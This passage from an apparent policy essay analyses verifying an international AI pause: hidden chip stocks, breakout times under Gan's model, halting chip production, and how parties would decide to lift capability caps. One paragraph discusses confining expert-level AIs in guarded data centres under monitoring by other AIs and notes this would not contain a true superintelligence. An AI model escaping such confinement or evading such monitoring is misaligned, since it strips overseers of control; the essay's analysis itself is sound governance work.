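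Five years is more than three times Gan's 18.9 months and almost twice his best case, and the ten years in the inference-only proposal is more than six times the 18.9 months. But Gan's figures don't apply directly to Plan A, because he assumes that the secret programme's research capacity grows with the country's computing power. In Plan A, inspectors locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips and send all new ones to data centres that both sides audit. A secret programme would have only the missing 1.5 per cent, and that stock wouldn't grow. According to Astral Codex Ten, the planners estimate that such a programme would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

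The missing share is still large in absolute terms. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier chips today, and 1.5 per cent of them would be about 300,000. If each were as fast as an H100, they could finish the 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP run from the first section in about 12 days. That would undermine a pause at today's frontier but not Plan A, which would already permit far more capable models than such a run produces.

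The planners don't expect their agreement to last forever. Astral Codex Ten gives three reasons to finish within a decade or two. Treaties break down, as the nuclear agreement with Iran did after about two years. Hidden chips eventually catch up. Chips and algorithms also improve, and once a university could train a dangerous model, no two governments could verify an agreement.

*Plan A* limits capabilities mainly by restricting algorithms. In its suggestions for further work, *Plan A* says that a version based mainly on limiting compute would be easier to enforce. The current version has plenty of compute. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, report that the number of AIs in the scenario doubles once or twice a year and that tradable permits limit this growth. Doubling twice a year matches the growth in computing power that Gan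 assumes.

### What a halt in chip production would change

Gan's result depends on growing compute, so it should no longer hold if production of training-capable chips stops. With growth set to zero, his equation for the follower gives a breakout time of about 15 months, whether the breakout starts in the first month of the pause or the hundredth. The burden of inspections on each country would then be about 0.7 after either one year or ten, well below the 1.5 it gains. In this example, the agreement could last indefinitely.

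Factories would have to stop making training-capable chips early in the pause. If they stopped after one year, a breakout would take about 10 months from then on, and inspections would still be affordable. If they stopped after two years, a breakout would take about 6.6 months, slightly less than the 6.9 months that the countries in Gan's analysis need. Inspection-friendly replacements, such as inference-only chips, may take up to four years to reach production, so governments might have to halt production of training-capable chips well before the replacements are ready.

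Governments could halt the few factories that make frontier chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't believe anyone could currently build another in secret. A secret factory would become more feasible if dangerous models needed only simpler chips, but by then a hidden data centre would be even harder to find than a hidden factory.

A halt in chip production doesn't stop training methods from becoming more efficient, and in Gan's equation a better method has much the same effect as more chips. If a secret programme's methods improved threefold a year and every improvement counted as extra compute, the deadline would move only from month 18.9 to about month 25, even with no new chips. This is a crude test, because it assumes somebody keeps discovering better methods and the programme gets all of them. But it suggests a halt would add only a few months unless research slowed as well. If methods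 improved only 1.4-fold a year, the deadline would be several years away.

The halt also means giving up benefits of growing compute. In Plan A, these include cures for diseases and a large income for everyone, and they give governments a reason to stay in the agreement. Inference-only chips would keep some of the benefits.

### Who decides when the limit ends

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes holding back superintelligence "until such a time as it can be developed safely". The parties would still have to agree on how to tell when that is. Under Plan A, the United States and China raise a shared ceiling on capabilities together, so either country can refuse to raise it. A blocking minority could do the same in a flexHEG quorum.

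The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a way to make the judgement, though for American companies rather than a treaty. Several independent assessors would work inside each company with the same access as its employees and estimate the risk of the company's plans for a coming period. The government would average their estimates and forbid any plan whose risk was above a ceiling, such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe a month.

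That ceiling is very high. A single company that stayed exactly at it for five years would have a 45 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a catastrophic failure once in a billion flight hours. The AI Futures Project chose its figure partly because the United States would be acting alone and trying to stay ahead of China, so the parties to a joint pause could demand far less risk. The group also acknowledges that the estimates would still be subjective, that companies would put pressure on the assessors, and that a government could use the process against a company it disliked.

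Verified AI would settle part of the argument, because every state could check the proof for itself, but states could still disagree about the world model the proof relies on. Suppose a proof shows that a system has at most a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe if the model is right. Suppose also that American assessors think there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is badly wrong, while Chinese assessors think the chance is 10 per cent. The upper limit on the risk is then about 1 per cent for the Americans and 10 per cent for the Chinese. If the treaty allows 2 per cent, they will vote differently, and a better proof won't change either vote. To agree, they would need evidence about the model, such as a comparison of years of its predictions with what happened.

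Another problem is that a system has to exist before anyone can prove it is safe, and a general system may need more training than the cap allows. The parties might therefore have to approve the training run based on a plan, before they have a safety guarantee. They could reduce the danger by training the system in a jointly guarded data centre, encrypting it so that it runs only there, and deleting it if the proof fails. Plan A relies on similar confinement for its expert-level AIs, which would help solve the safety problem while AIs from other companies and countries monitored them. Astral Codex Ten accepts that this wouldn't contain a true superintelligence, so the method is less reliable for more capable systems.

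If a system is proven safe, the safest rule change is to exempt only that system, because lifting the cap for everybody would also free developers whose systems have no safety guarantee. A flexHEG could allow the exemption by recognising the system's fingerprint. Inference-only chips couldn't train a second verified system, so factories would have to start making training-capable chips again, and every party would have to trust the controls on them.

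An agreement also needs a rule for what happens if no guarantee arrives. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo would let the pause continue indefinitely if the safety problem remained unsolved. That avoids putting pressure on researchers but removes a protection that a fixed end date provides. In Gan's example, cheating stops being worthwhile shortly before the scheduled restart, because the other side will resume before the cheater can catch up. Without a restart date, a cheater can always expect to have enough time. The parties could instead agree on two-year terms and renew them, tightening inspections each time, but every renewal would give an impatient government a chance to leave.
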